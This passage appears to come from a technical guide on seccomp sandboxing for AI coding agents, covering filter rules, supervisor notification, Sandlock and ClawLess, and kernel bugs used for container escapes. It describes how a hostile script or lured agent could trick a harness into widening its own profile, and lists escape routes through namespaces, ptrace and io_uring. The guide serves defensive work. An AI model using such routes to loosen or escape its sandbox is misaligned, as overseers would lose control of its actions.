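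If the script has to connect directly, it needs `socket`, `connect`, `sendto`, `recvfrom`, `setsockopt`, `getsockopt`, `getpeername` and `poll`. These calls open a large amount of network code, and the arguments of `socket` determine most of what the script can reach. All three are plain numbers that a filter can check:

- The address family should be 2 or 10, for IPv4 and IPv6. This excludes netlink sockets, which evalbox blocks because they lead to the kernel's packet filter and its past bugs.
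- The lowest four bits of the type should be 1, for a stream. The higher bits hold flags that programs set freely.
- The protocol should be 0 or 6, for ordinary TCP. Other numbers can select less common protocols with kernel code of their own.

It is easy to forget to mask the socket type. According to a comment in evalbox's code, the filter masks the type before checking for raw sockets, but the code compares the whole value with 3, so a raw socket with any flag set passes the check. This does little harm, because raw sockets also require a capability that the process should lack. In an allowlist, the same mistake breaks ordinary programs, because Python sets a flag on every socket it opens.

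A seccomp filter cannot restrict which website the script connects to, because the system call passes the address as a pointer, which the filter cannot follow. The operator can instead send the traffic through a proxy that checks destinations. The proxy can also look up names, so the script doesn't need the datagram sockets that name lookups normally use.

### Who approves an addition

If a harness automated all this by adding each refused call to the profile, or by asking the model whether the call is necessary, an attacker could choose which calls the profile allows. Any process can put a call in the log by making it. The program name in the log is also unreliable, because a process can change its own name with `PR_SET_NAME`, which the example profile permits. A hostile script can also print an error message that gives a convincing reason for needing a certain call, and the model reads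 that message as part of the command's output.

*ClawLess* assumes that agents will eventually be lured into malicious behaviour, because they constantly read unchecked content. One of its basic rules is that a sandbox may not have more permissions than the agent, and the agent may not have more than the monitor that supervises it. An agent that could extend its own profile would break this rule.

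The agent can find the call in the log, look for a fallback, and draft the rule with a reason. A person or a fixed policy outside the agent's control then decides whether to add it. The profile must be stored where neither the agent nor its tool processes can write to it.

Operators sometimes prepare several profiles in advance and let the harness choose one for each command. If a request from the model is enough to get a wider profile, an attacker who controls the model can get the widest one, and only that profile's restrictions will apply. The harness should base its choice on something the model does not control, such as which fixed tool is about to start.

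### Three ways to add a call

The kernel cannot loosen an installed filter, so an approved call has to reach the script in another way.

| Method | Who gains the call | Effect on work in progress | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart under a wider profile | The whole script | The script starts again | Short scripts and low-risk calls |
| Separate process with its own profile | Only the new process | The script can wait for the result | Fixed helpers, such as a converter or a downloader |
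| Supervisor through user notification | The script, one request at a time | The script continues | Decisions that depend on a file name or address |

Restarting the script is the simplest option, but the second run may repeat what the first already did, such as appending lines to a file. A restart also lets the whole script make the added calls, including code unrelated to the converter.

For the PDF example, a separate process is the best choice. The harness runs `pdftotext` under its own profile and gives the text to the script, whose profile stays at 48 calls. This also limits the damage if a malicious PDF exploits a bug in the converter. *Sandlock* supports such chains directly. In its example, one process reads a private file and pipes the text to another, which cannot open the file's folder. A compromised converter could still send misleading text to the script, because the chain does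 not restrict what each process passes on.

A supervisor avoids the restart only if the filter already returns `USER_NOTIF` for the call when the script starts. A profile author who can't predict the calls could make `USER_NOTIF` the default action and have the supervisor refuse any call it does not recognise.

### User notification, step by step

Arch Linux's *seccomp_unotify(2)* lists four operations for the supervisor: receive a notification, send an answer, check that a notification is still valid, and add an open file to the waiting process. A request goes through these steps:

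1. The child process installs its filter with the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_NEW_LISTENER`. The kernel returns a file descriptor, which is a number that refers to an open file or channel. The child passes this descriptor to the supervisor. The new filter already applies, so it has to permit the call that does this, unless the supervisor copies the descriptor itself.
2. The tool process makes a call for which the filter returns `USER_NOTIF`. The kernel suspends the thread and queues a notification with an identifier, the process number and the usual record of the call.
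3. The supervisor receives the notification.
4. If the decision depends on data behind a pointer, the supervisor copies the data from the process's memory and checks that the notification is still valid. Without this check, the process could have died and another could have taken its number, so that the supervisor would have read the wrong memory.
5. The supervisor answers with an error, with a result, or with an instruction to let the call continue.
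6. The kernel wakes the thread, which receives the error or result or runs the call.

The descriptor belongs to the filter rather than to one process. If the tool process creates children, their notifications arrive on the same descriptor, and several supervisor threads can read from it.

### The race, and how to avoid it

Brauner (2019), in *[PATCH 1/4] seccomp*, proposed the supervisor response that lets a call continue. This response creates a check-then-use race if the supervisor based its decision on memory that a pointer argument refers to, because the kernel reads that memory again when the call continues, and another thread may have changed it since the check. The Linux kernel documentation advises copying the data first, which makes the supervisor's decision consistent but does not make the kernel use the copy.

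A supervisor can safely let a call continue if the supervisor's decision depends only on numbers in the registers, or if no untrusted code can write to the memory the call's arguments point to. The second condition holds for the `execve` that starts Python, because the script isn't running yet. A supervisor could therefore replace the launcher by letting the first `execve` continue and refusing all later ones.

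In other cases, the supervisor should perform the call itself. To open a file, it copies the path once, checks the copy and opens the file at the copied path. It then adds the open file to the script's process and returns the new descriptor number as the call's result. The script's own call never runs, so changing the path in memory has no effect. For `connect`, *Sandlock* copies the script's socket into the supervisor and connects it to an address that the supervisor has already checked.

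A supervisor can now add the file and send the answer in one operation. This used to take two, and according to a Linux kernel commit message, a signal could interrupt the process between them, so that the process received the file but its call failed.

Performing calls for the script creates a different risk. The supervisor acts with its own rights, so Landlock's limits on the script don't apply to files the supervisor opens. The supervisor must also resolve relative paths from the script's current folder, where a symbolic link may point to the user's private keys. To avoid following such a link, it can open files with `openat2` and set the option that refuses any path leading out of a given folder.

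Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v4 3/6] seccomp*, proposed a way to let a call continue without the race. The supervisor would put the checked data in sealed, read-only memory inside the process, where other threads could not change it, and the kernel would run the call with its pointers redirected to that memory. The method would also work for `execve`, which a supervisor can't perform on another process's behalf. The kernel documentation of November 2026 does not describe this feature, so a harness cannot rely on it.

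### Calls that a signal interrupts

A signal can interrupt a call while it waits for the supervisor. This caused trouble for Go programs because Go's runtime tries to interrupt any system call that lasts more than 10 milliseconds, as Dhillon (2022), in *[PATCH v4 0/3] Handle seccomp notification preemption* explained. A supervisor could be halfway through mounting a file system when the process gave up on the call. Dhillon added the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_WAIT_KILLABLE_RECV`, which makes the process ignore all signals except fatal ones from the time the supervisor receives the notification until its answer arrives.

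That flag has no effect on a signal that arrives while the notification is still in the queue. The call can then fail with `EINTR` ("interrupted") without having run. Some programs never retry certain calls, such as `close`, after this error. A newer flag, `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_RESTART_BEFORE_RECV`, makes the kernel run the program's signal handler, discard the notification and restart the call. The filter then runs again and may queue a new notification.

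According to the kernel documentation, the supervisor may wake up and find no notification to receive, in which case it gets the error ENOENT and should wait again. It must also check the restarted call from the beginning, because the signal handler may have changed the data that the call's pointers refer to. Each restart puts the request at the end of the queue, so frequent signals can delay a call indefinitely. A harness can set both flags to cover the time before and after the supervisor receives the notification.

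The restart flag appears in the Linux kernel documentation of 9 November 2026 but not in the documentation for version 7.1. Linux 7.4 was then in development and had nearly reached its fifth release candidate by the end of the month, according to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026). The flag was therefore added in 7.2, 7.3 or during the development of 7.4. Kernels without the flag reject it, so a harness can try to install the filter with the flag and, if that fails, install it without.

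### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (May 2026) combines these methods on a developer's machine without root or containers. It uses the split described earlier, with fixed rules in the kernel and a supervisor for run-time decisions, and also refuses any operation that neither layer can check safely.

The harness creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules, installs the filter and waits until the supervisor is ready before starting the command. Sandlock's filter is a denylist, since it refuses a fixed set of calls, refers others to the supervisor and permits the rest. The paper describes the refused set as conservative and focused on calls for which Landlock has no equivalent, but it does not list the refused calls.

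The supervisor handles these calls:

| Calls | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `clone`, `fork`, `vfork`, `clone3` | Limiting the number of processes |
| `mmap`, `munmap`, `brk` | Limiting memory |
| `connect`, `bind` and the sending calls | Checking destinations and performing the call |
| `openat`, `unlinkat`, `mkdirat`, `renameat2`, `getdents64` | Redirecting changes to a copy that the user can accept or discard |
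| `execve` and its relatives | Showing the command's arguments to the harness before it starts |

Sandlock cannot perform `execve` itself, so before reading the arguments it uses `ptrace` to stop every thread and process that could change them. If the system's settings prevent this, Sandlock refuses the call. Otherwise, the harness can react to the command, for instance by removing network access when the tests start. The paper says not to rely on the command's name as a barrier, because an attacker can rename a program.

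On a laptop-class processor with Linux 6.18, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of `/bin/echo`, for a total of about 6, while Docker took roughly 44 times as long. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so the difference is noticeable.

The team also tested the Redis database with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients:

| | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
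| Read requests per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed throughput. The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, under which the supervisor does very little once the server is running. The test is therefore good evidence that the filter and Landlock add little overhead, but not that a supervisor adds little.

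In a separate test that sent short messages back and forth, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds when the supervisor had to perform each sending call. The extra 35 microseconds are negligible for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Creating a process takes about 530 microseconds with the tracking that protects `execve`, so a build that starts 10,000 processes would spend about five seconds creating them.

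Ten simple checks of permitted and forbidden operations gave the expected results, such as refusing access to a file outside the permitted folders. None simulated an attacker trying to escape. Python, `make`, Node.js and pytest also ran unmodified, but the team has not yet tested agent tools systematically.

*Sandlock* excludes kernel vulnerabilities from its threat model and recommends a small virtual machine where hostile users share a computer. Its results therefore do not measure protection against kernel exploits, which is the main benefit of a seccomp filter for a tool process. An operator who also wants that protection could add an allowlist, such as the 48-call profile plus any other calls Sandlock needs to start. evalbox combines filters in this way, with an allowlist that limits which calls can run and a separate filter that refers 12 permitted file calls to a supervisor.

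*ClawLess* aims to protect the host's kernel from the agent, whereas Sandlock has to trust that kernel. It runs the agent on gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself so that few reach the real kernel, and checks calls with eBPF programs. Its policies can also depend on earlier actions. For example, one rule blocks outgoing network traffic once the agent has read a sensitive file, which a seccomp filter cannot do. ClawLess checks its policies for contradictions with a logic solver before enforcing them. This approach requires trusting more software. The paper assumes that gVisor has no vulnerabilities, though it acknowledges that no such software exists. It justifies choosing gVisor by counting one known vulnerability in it over ten years, against 37 in Docker, but such counts also depend on how many people have looked for bugs. Loading eBPF programs also normally requires privileges,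 so Sandlock is easier to use on a developer's own machine, while ClawLess suits an operator who controls the host and expects kernel exploits.

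## Privilege-escalation classes that a filter closes

A Linux process can gain extra rights by using a powerful but poorly guarded interface, or by triggering a bug in kernel code it can reach. A filter blocks either route if it needs a system call that the profile refuses. The reasons Docker and ai-jail give for blocking calls fall mostly into five classes: direct control of the machine, user namespaces, access to other processes, complex interfaces that few programs use, and opening files by handle. Programs that always run as root need a different defence, because a filter cannot recognise them.

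### Direct control of the machine

Some calls exist only to administer the whole machine. Docker's table of blocked calls names the capability that guards most of them:

| Right gained | Calls | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running new code inside the kernel | `init_module`, `finit_module` | `CAP_SYS_MODULE` |
| Replacing the kernel or restarting the machine | `kexec_load`, `kexec_file_load`, `reboot` | `CAP_SYS_BOOT` |
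| Changing which files appear where | `mount`, `umount2`, `pivot_root` and the newer mount calls | `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` |
| Using hardware ports directly | `ioperm`, `iopl` | `CAP_SYS_RAWIO` |
| Changing the system clock | `settimeofday`, `clock_settime`, `clock_adjtime` | `CAP_SYS_TIME` |

An ordinary user's process has none of these capabilities, so the kernel refuses the calls with or without a filter. The filter rule refuses them all, whatever their arguments. This breaks almost nothing, since compilers, test runners and package managers don't make these calls.

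The second check matters when the first is missing. Many operators run agents as root inside a container, sometimes with extra capabilities. Docker's `--privileged` option grants every capability and disables Docker's default seccomp profile, so a filter installed by the harness may be the only one left.

Module loading and `kexec_load` require the relevant capability on the host itself, but `mount` requires it only inside a user namespace.

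Kernel developers announced CVE-2022-0492, a privilege-escalation flaw in the older version of control groups, on 4 February 2022. In that version, an administrator can name a program for the kernel to run as root, with every capability, when a group's last process ends. According to Unit 42's *New Linux Vulnerability CVE-2022-0492 Affecting Cgroups* (2022), the kernel did not check whether the process that chose the program was privileged. Containers can normally only read that setting, so a hostile container first needed a writable mount of its own.

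A filter that blocks `mount` closes this route. AppArmor and SELinux, which enforce access rules set by a Linux system's administrator, also close it because their container policies forbid mounting. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0492* notes that the SELinux policy on its OpenShift container platform blocks the bug by default. Old kernel bugs still matter when choosing a profile. On 2 June 2026, more than four years after this one was announced, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

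Even if a filter refuses `init_module`, the kernel may still load a module itself when a program opens a socket in an address family whose code is not yet loaded. The argument rule on `socket` described earlier prevents this for the families it refuses.

### User namespaces

According to Docker's table, creating most kinds of namespace requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, but creating a user namespace does not. The filter may therefore be the only check on creating a user namespace, and a process that creates one can then create the other kinds.

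The `no_new_privs` flag does not stop a process from gaining capabilities inside a new user namespace, because the kernel does not count them as new privileges (McVittie, 2024, *Linux*). bubblewrap always sets the flag, but its sandboxed programs can still create user namespaces unless something else stops them.

CVE-2022-0185 became public on 18 January 2022. The disclosure quoted by Haxby (2022) in *Linux kernel* describes a faulty length check in the code that reads mount options. The faulty check let a process write past the end of a block of kernel memory. The people who found the bug had working attacks that gained root on Ubuntu 20.04 and escaped from a container on Google's hardened operating system. The bug had been in every release since Linux 5.1.

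A process needed `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` to reach the faulty code, but only in its current namespace, so an ordinary user could gain the capability by creating a user namespace. The code serves `fsconfig`, one of the newer mount calls, so a denylist that named only `mount` would not have blocked access to it.

The two bugs of 2022 compare as follows:

| | CVE-2022-0185 | CVE-2022-0492 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Wrong length check | Missing privilege check |
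| Who could exploit it through a user namespace | An ordinary user or a container | A container process running as root |
| Filter rule | Refuse new user namespaces | Refuse new user namespaces |
| Other protection | A fixed kernel, or a host setting that disables unprivileged user namespaces | A fixed kernel, the same host setting, AppArmor or SELinux |

CrowdStrike's *CVE-2022-0185* demonstrates the rule on Kubernetes. A container under the runtime's default profile tried to create a user namespace and got "Operation not permitted", even though it was running as root. The administrator had to request this profile in the container's settings, because Kubernetes does not apply one unless configured to.

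Unit 42 counted CVE-2022-0492 as the third kernel bug in a few months that allowed container escapes. In all three cases, seccomp together with AppArmor or SELinux was enough to prevent the escape. Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells container security, but anyone can test the conditions its argument rests on. Three bugs are too small a sample to conclude that seccomp alone stops most container escapes, and exploiting some kernel bugs takes only common system calls.

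A process can create or enter a namespace through several system calls, so the filter should refuse `unshare` and `setns`, permit `clone` only without namespace flags, and return "not implemented" for `clone3`.

### Sandboxes that need a user namespace

A filter that blocks the creation of user namespaces conflicts with bubblewrap, the program that Codex, Claude Code and ai-jail use for isolation. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, bubblewrap needs a user namespace unless root starts it. If the harness installs the filter before starting bubblewrap, bubblewrap inherits it and fails.

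The solution is to build the sandbox first and install the filter afterwards:

1. The harness starts bubblewrap while it can still create namespaces.
2. bubblewrap creates the user namespace and the others, then sets up the files that the command may see.
3. It gives up its capabilities and sets `no_new_privs`.
4. bubblewrap, or a small trusted program that it starts, installs the filter.
5. That process calls `execve` to start the agent's command.

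The agent's code doesn't run until step 5, so it cannot use the system calls that bubblewrap needed. Codex uses this order. Its change log, *linux sandbox*, mentions an inner command that applies seccomp and then starts the requested program. ai-jail also applies its filter inside the bubblewrap sandbox.

bubblewrap can install the filter itself but does not write one. McVittie explains that some systems install bubblewrap as a program that runs as root, and the code for generating filters would add too much attack surface there. The harness instead compiles the filter in advance, for instance with libseccomp, and passes it to bubblewrap through an open file. If the harness passes several, each one except the last has to permit the `prctl` call that installs a filter.

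bubblewrap also has a separate way to stop further user namespaces, the option `--disable-userns`. It limits the number of user namespaces to one and then enters a nested namespace that cannot raise the limit. Development versions of Flatpak, which packages desktop applications in bubblewrap sandboxes, use both this option and a filter. McVittie calls this possibly redundant but safer. For ai-jail, the option would close the gap left by `clone3` without any change to the filter.

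An administrator can also forbid user namespaces on the whole machine, which protects even programs that have no filter. Bitdefender recommended this in January 2022 for machines that could not yet get the fixed kernel. But Debian warns that bubblewrap, a sandbox that an agent may depend on, does not work when the limit on user namespaces is zero.

A harness then has to handle cases where it can't create a namespace. One earlier version of Codex skipped its read-only mounts and continued with Landlock alone. OpenAI (2026) later added a test that runs bubblewrap before the first command and detects failures caused by refused namespaces. A visible warning is better than a silent fallback, which may leave the operator relying on a protection that isn't there.

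The rule also breaks programs that build their own sandboxes, most importantly web browsers. Coding agents often start Chromium to test a website, and Chromium uses user namespaces to isolate the code that draws pages. Its older alternative is a helper program that runs as root, but `no_new_privs` disables that helper, as a user points out in Whonix's *What is the difference between this sandbox and the sandbox in Flatpak*. With neither method available, Chromium stops with an error.

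Developers often respond by switching off Chromium's sandbox, which exposes the rest of the tool process to any hostile page. Flatpak instead lets a program request a second sandbox beside its own. According to McVittie, this takes more work than starting a child process because the two sides have to share data explicitly. An agent harness could similarly run the browser as a separate tool with its own profile and send it commands.

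Building container images can cause the same problem. GitHub developer F30 publishes a looser version of Docker's default profile for building images inside a container. Giving such a profile only to the build tool is safer than giving it to every command the agent runs.

### Access to other processes

The harness and its tool processes usually run under the same user account. By default, Linux often lets a user's programs inspect and change each other, because debuggers depend on this. An attacker who controls a tool process could therefore inspect and change the harness, which has no filter and may hold the model provider's API key. This would let the attacker escape the sandbox, though not necessarily gain root.

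`ptrace` lets one process control another, including its memory and registers. `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev` copy memory between processes. `pidfd_getfd`, added in Linux 5.6, copies an open file or socket from another process. The rule is to refuse all four. ai-jail and the Codex filter in Zerobox refuse the first three but not `pidfd_getfd`. This is another omission that is easy to overlook with a denylist.

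The Linux kernel documentation warns that seccomp sandboxes must not permit `ptrace` "without extreme care", even between two sandboxed processes, because the kernel does not repeat the seccomp check after notifying a debugger. The debugger could therefore replace a permitted call with a forbidden one.

Before Linux 4.8, released in 2016, a process could use `ptrace` to bypass a seccomp filter, because a debugger could change a system call after the filter had checked it. Since 4.8, the kernel has run the filter again after the debugger acts. Docker therefore blocks `ptrace` only on kernels before 4.8, and the `seccomp` manual page limits its warning about the bypass to the same versions. Blocking `ptrace` is still sensible for an agent, because on any kernel the agent could avoid its filter by attaching to an unfiltered process, such as the harness.

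A bug in `ptrace` itself, CVE-2019-13272, let a local user gain root because the kernel recorded the wrong credentials when one process began tracing another. Linux 5.1.17 fixed the bug. A filter that blocks `ptrace` removes the interface the bug needed, and an SELinux setting that forbids `ptrace` could also have stopped it.

The filter does not block every route into another process. Linux also exposes each process's memory as a file under `/proc`, which a program opens with `openat` like any other file. A separate process namespace, which bubblewrap creates with `--unshare-pid`, closes all these routes if the sandbox also gets its own `/proc`, because the tool process then cannot see the harness or refer to it in a system call. Running the harness under a different user account would also help.

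A sandboxed program can also influence programs outside the sandbox through a shared terminal. The `ioctl` command `TIOCSTI` places characters in a terminal's input as if the user had typed them. The bubblewrap manual recommends blocking this command or starting a new terminal session, and cites CVE-2017-5226, in which sandboxed programs could run commands outside the sandbox. Since Linux 6.2, an administrator can also disable `TIOCSTI` for unprivileged programs.

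Flatpak's first filter rule for `TIOCSTI` compared all 64 bits of the argument, the mistake described earlier for `socket`. Its developers corrected the rule in 2019 (CVE-2019-10063). An allowlist of `ioctl` commands, like the one in the spreadsheet profile, avoids this problem because an altered command number matches nothing on the list.

Refusing `ptrace` mainly affects debugging. `gdb` and `strace` stop working, and so does LeakSanitizer, which checks for memory leaks at the end of C and C++ tests and uses `ptrace` to pause the program's threads. Many projects run LeakSanitizer as part of their normal tests, so the agent may see a test fail even though the code is correct. The harness can turn off leak checking for these tests or run them in a separate sandbox that permits `ptrace` but contains no other valuable process.

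### Complex interfaces that few programs use

Ordinary processes can call some large parts of the kernel without being root, although few programs need them. They may expose sensitive information, contain exploitable bugs or make other bugs easier to exploit:

| Calls | Normal use | Danger | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bpf` | Loading tracing and network programs into the kernel | A bug in the kernel's checks on these programs can expose kernel memory | A kernel setting that reserves `bpf` for privileged users |
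| `perf_event_open` | Measuring a program's performance | It can reveal information about the host | A kernel setting that limits what users may measure |
| `userfaultfd` | Moving running processes between machines | An attacker can delay the kernel's access to memory and so exploit timing bugs | A default limit for unprivileged users since Linux 5.11 |
| `add_key`, `keyctl`, `request_key` | Storing passwords and encryption keys in the kernel | Docker notes that containers do not have separate keyrings | A separate user account |

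ai-jail's code says that nearly every modern exploit of one common type of memory bug uses `userfaultfd`. That seems exaggerated for current kernels. Under the default settings since Linux 5.11, an unprivileged process can no longer use the call to pause the kernel, which is the feature attackers wanted. A profile should still refuse it, because administrators can change the setting and almost no agent command needs the call.

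Refusing the calls in this table can break a few legitimate programs. Performance tools such as `perf` need `perf_event_open`, and some company login systems keep their credentials in the kernel keyring. An operator who asks an agent to optimise a program may want a separate profile that allows the profiler to use `perf_event_open`.

### io_uring and its newer restrictions

io_uring has the strongest record of serious bugs among these interfaces. Seccomp does not check its queued operations, because they wait in shared memory instead of arriving as separate system calls.

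Google runs a programme that pays researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel. In June 2023, Google reported that 60% of the previous year's submissions had used io_uring (Google, 2023). It had paid about $1 million for those submissions, out of $1.8 million since the programme began. Every submission that defeated Google's experimental protections used io_uring.

These figures are dated, and they partly reflect where researchers chose to look, since large rewards for work on one component give others a reason to study it. Even so, Google concluded that only trusted components should use io_uring. Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities* reports that Google disabled it in ChromeOS and used a seccomp filter to block Android apps from using it.

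HackerNoon's *Kubernetes Security Starts With the Syscall* lists three io_uring bugs from 2021 to 2023 that allowed privilege escalation. Docker's default profile now blocks all three io_uring system calls. The article claims that the default container profile leaves io_uring open because io_uring is newer than the profile, but that cannot be the reason for an allowlist, which blocks any call it does not list. Operators who use an older Docker version or a different container runtime should test whether io_uring is blocked.

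Codex's filter for commands without network access did not block the io_uring calls until 6 February 2026, according to *linux sandbox*. Before then, a process could have used io_uring to get around the rule on internet sockets, unless another layer stopped it.

Kernels of 2026 offer several ways to restrict io_uring:

| Restriction | Available since | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp rule on `io_uring_setup` | Linux 5.1, the first with io_uring | Whether a process can create a queue |
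| List of operations for one queue | Linux 5.10 | Which operations that queue accepts |
| Kernel setting `io_uring_disabled` | Linux 6.6 | Who on the machine can create a queue |
| Filters on operations | Linux 7.0 | Which operations a process and its children can submit, in some cases by argument |

Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, explains that he added the last method because containers that needed filtering had to disable io_uring completely. The older restrictions could only switch an operation on or off for one queue. Larabel (2026), in *Linux 7.0 Adds Support for BPF Filtering to IO_uring*, reported in February that the new method would be part of Linux 7.0.

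The new io_uring filters use classic BPF, like seccomp. A filter can, for example, inspect the address family, type and protocol of a new socket, so a harness could permit file operations but refuse internet sockets. Child processes inherit the filters and can only add stricter ones. According to the manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, a filter doesn't restrict queues that existed before the process registered it. The harness should therefore register the filter in a new child process that has no queue.

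Unlike seccomp, these filters can inspect some values behind a pointer without a check-then-use race, because they run after the kernel has copied an operation's data from the process's memory. For `openat2`, a filter can check the options that control how the kernel follows a path.

However, with this order, some of an operation's code runs before the filter can refuse it. The code for creating and managing queues also stays reachable. The new filters are useful for enforcing a rule such as "no internet sockets", but they remove less attack surface than a seccomp rule on `io_uring_setup`. The operator would also have to keep a second profile consistent with the first.

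For an agent's shell, it is still better to refuse all three io_uring calls. Most software that can use io_uring also works without it. PostgreSQL 18, for instance, supports it but does not use it by default. Refusing the calls mainly affects work on programs written specifically for io_uring. An operator could run those programs' tests in a virtual machine or use the new filters on Linux 7.0.

### Opening files by handle

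A program normally opens a file by its path, and a container limits which paths the program can see. `open_by_handle_at` opens a file by its handle, an identifier internal to the file system. This requires no path lookup, so a process with the right capability could reach files on the same file system but outside the container. A root process could read the host's password file this way.

Docker's table describes `open_by_handle_at` as the "cause of an old container breakout". The breakout became public in June 2014 and worked on Docker versions before 1.0, which let containers keep the `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH` capability. Docker 1.0 stopped the attack by removing that capability from containers by default, and Docker's seccomp profile later added a second check on the call.

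The filter should refuse `open_by_handle_at`. `name_to_handle_at` only returns a handle, so it can stay on the allowlist if a program needs it. In 2024, kernel developers relaxed the capability check on `open_by_handle_at` so that some processes inside containers can open files by handle. The new conditions are meant to limit these processes to files they could already reach, but blocking the call also protects against errors in that check.

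Hardly any agent work needs this call. Its main users are user-space file servers and tools that save and restore running processes.

### Programs that run as root

When `execve` runs a setuid program such as `sudo`, the kernel gives it the rights of the file's owner, usually root. A filter cannot check which file `execve` names, so it cannot block `sudo` and still allow a compiler. Blocking the `setuid` system call does not help either, because a setuid program already has root's rights when it starts.

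In January 2022, the security company Qualys disclosed a bug in `pkexec`, a setuid program that many Linux distributions install by default. The bug (CVE-2021-4034) let any local user become root. A seccomp profile for a shell has to permit `execve`, so it would not have stopped a tool process from starting `pkexec`. With `no_new_privs` set, `pkexec` would have started with only the user's rights, so exploiting the bug would not have given the attacker root.

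Most agent sandboxes already set the `no_new_privs` flag, since an unprivileged process needs it to install a filter. Docker normally leaves it off, so `sudo` can still work inside a container under the full default profile. Operators who run agents in Docker should turn it on with the `no-new-privileges` option. According to Unit 42, CVE-2022-0492 put a container at risk if it ran as root or lacked the flag.

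The flag breaks commands such as `sudo apt install`, which agents often try when a library is missing. The operator can install common packages when building the container image, or have the harness install an approved package from outside the sandbox.

| Class | Calls | Rule | Agent work that the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control of the machine | `init_module`, `finit_module`, `kexec_load`, `kexec_file_load`, `reboot`, `mount` and the other mount calls | Refuse | Testing drivers and building disk images |
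| User namespaces | `unshare`, `setns`, `clone`, `clone3` | After the sandbox is ready, refuse the first two, check the flags of `clone` and return "not implemented" for `clone3` | Browser tests, container builds and sandboxes inside the sandbox |
| Access to other processes | `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev`, `pidfd_getfd`, `ioctl` | Refuse the first four, and refuse the `TIOCSTI` command of `ioctl` | Debugging, tracing and leak checks |
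| Complex interfaces | `bpf`, `perf_event_open`, `userfaultfd`, the three keyring calls and the three io_uring calls | Refuse | Performance measurement, some company logins and software that requires io_uring |
| Opening files by handle | `open_by_handle_at` | Refuse | Testing some file servers and backup tools |
| Setuid programs | `execve` | No filter rule: set `no_new_privs` | Installing system packages with `sudo` |

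## What a minimal profile leaves open

Even a minimal profile permits the calls that ordinary programs need. An attacker can misuse those calls or exploit bugs in the kernel code that handles them. Several kernel bugs disclosed in 2026 can be examined to see which ones a profile could have made unreachable.

### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a bug in kernel code that programs reach through sockets of the address family `AF_ALG`. These sockets let a program have the kernel encrypt or decrypt data. Few programs use them, because most encrypt data with a library such as OpenSSL. Researchers at the security company Theori disclosed the bug on 29 April 2026, according to The Hacker News.

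The bug lets an ordinary process change the page cache, which holds the kernel's in-memory copies of file contents. Docker (2026) explains that an attacker can temporarily alter any file the process can read, and can become root by altering a program that runs as root. The host and all its containers share one page cache, so a change made in one container also affects others that use the same image files. The attack works on every unpatched kernel since 2017 and requires no capabilities, only an `AF_ALG` socket.

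Docker's default profile permitted `AF_ALG` sockets (family 38). A profile limited to the socket families that an agent's tools need would have blocked them. Those families are local sockets (1), IPv4 (2), IPv6 (10) and netlink (16), which the tools need only for reading network routes. The operator would not have had to know about the bug, because the filter would have refused the call before the kernel created the socket. The spreadsheet profile permits no sockets.

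Docker once had a rule like this. Cormack's *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile* (2016) permitted the same four families plus raw packet sockets and refused all others, arguing that developers were less likely to have audited the old ones. Shepherd's *Dirty Frag* (May 2026) quoted Greg Dahlman, who named the same five families as the ones most people would use. Dahlman suggested listing the permitted families for a whole machine in one text file.

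Cormack had to withdraw his 2016 rule blocking obsolete socket families because of `socketcall`, an older system call that 32-bit x86 programs can use for all socket operations. Its first argument selects the operation, and its second is a pointer to an array with the real arguments. The rule treated that pointer as the address family. In *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*, Cormack advised anyone who still wanted the restriction to block all 32-bit calls and then filter `socket`.

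### Docker's response

Docker ran into the same problem in 2026. Docker's *release notes* (2026) give the sequence:

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 29.4.2 | The seccomp profile refuses `AF_ALG` in `socket` and refuses `socketcall` completely |
| 6 May | 29.4.3 | The profile permits `socketcall` again, and new AppArmor and SELinux rules refuse `AF_ALG` |
| 3 September | 29.8.0 | AppArmor and SELinux rules also stop containers from using `socketcall` to open sockets to virtual machines |
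| 16 November | 29.10.0 | The seccomp and AppArmor profiles refuse obsolete socket families |

The argument rule on `socket` was ready two days after the disclosure. Docker's developers knew the rule did not cover `socketcall` and thought they could block that call entirely. Linux 4.3 had given 32-bit x86 programs separate socket calls, so the developers assumed only old programs still used `socketcall`.

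Go's runtime and older versions of glibc use `socketcall` for every socket operation on 32-bit x86. The new rule blocking it therefore cut off networking for many 32-bit programs, including the game tool SteamCMD and some programs that run under Wine. Docker offered affected users a profile that permitted `socketcall`, but warned that containers using that profile were still vulnerable to Copy Fail. It also warned users not to turn seccomp off.

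Docker 29.4.3 moved the decision on whether to allow `AF_ALG` sockets to AppArmor and SELinux. They check the request when the kernel creates the socket. The kernel has read the address family by then, so the check works whichever system call the program used. AppArmor and SELinux can therefore refuse `AF_ALG` without blocking other uses of `socketcall`. Docker kept the seccomp rule on `socket` as an additional check.

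This protection depends on the host. The SELinux rules work only if the administrator starts Docker with SELinux support, which is off by default. On a host with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, a container can still open `AF_ALG` sockets through `socketcall`. In August 2026, three months after the reversal, a table in Docker's documentation still listed `socketcall` as refused, so testing the installed version is more reliable than checking the table.

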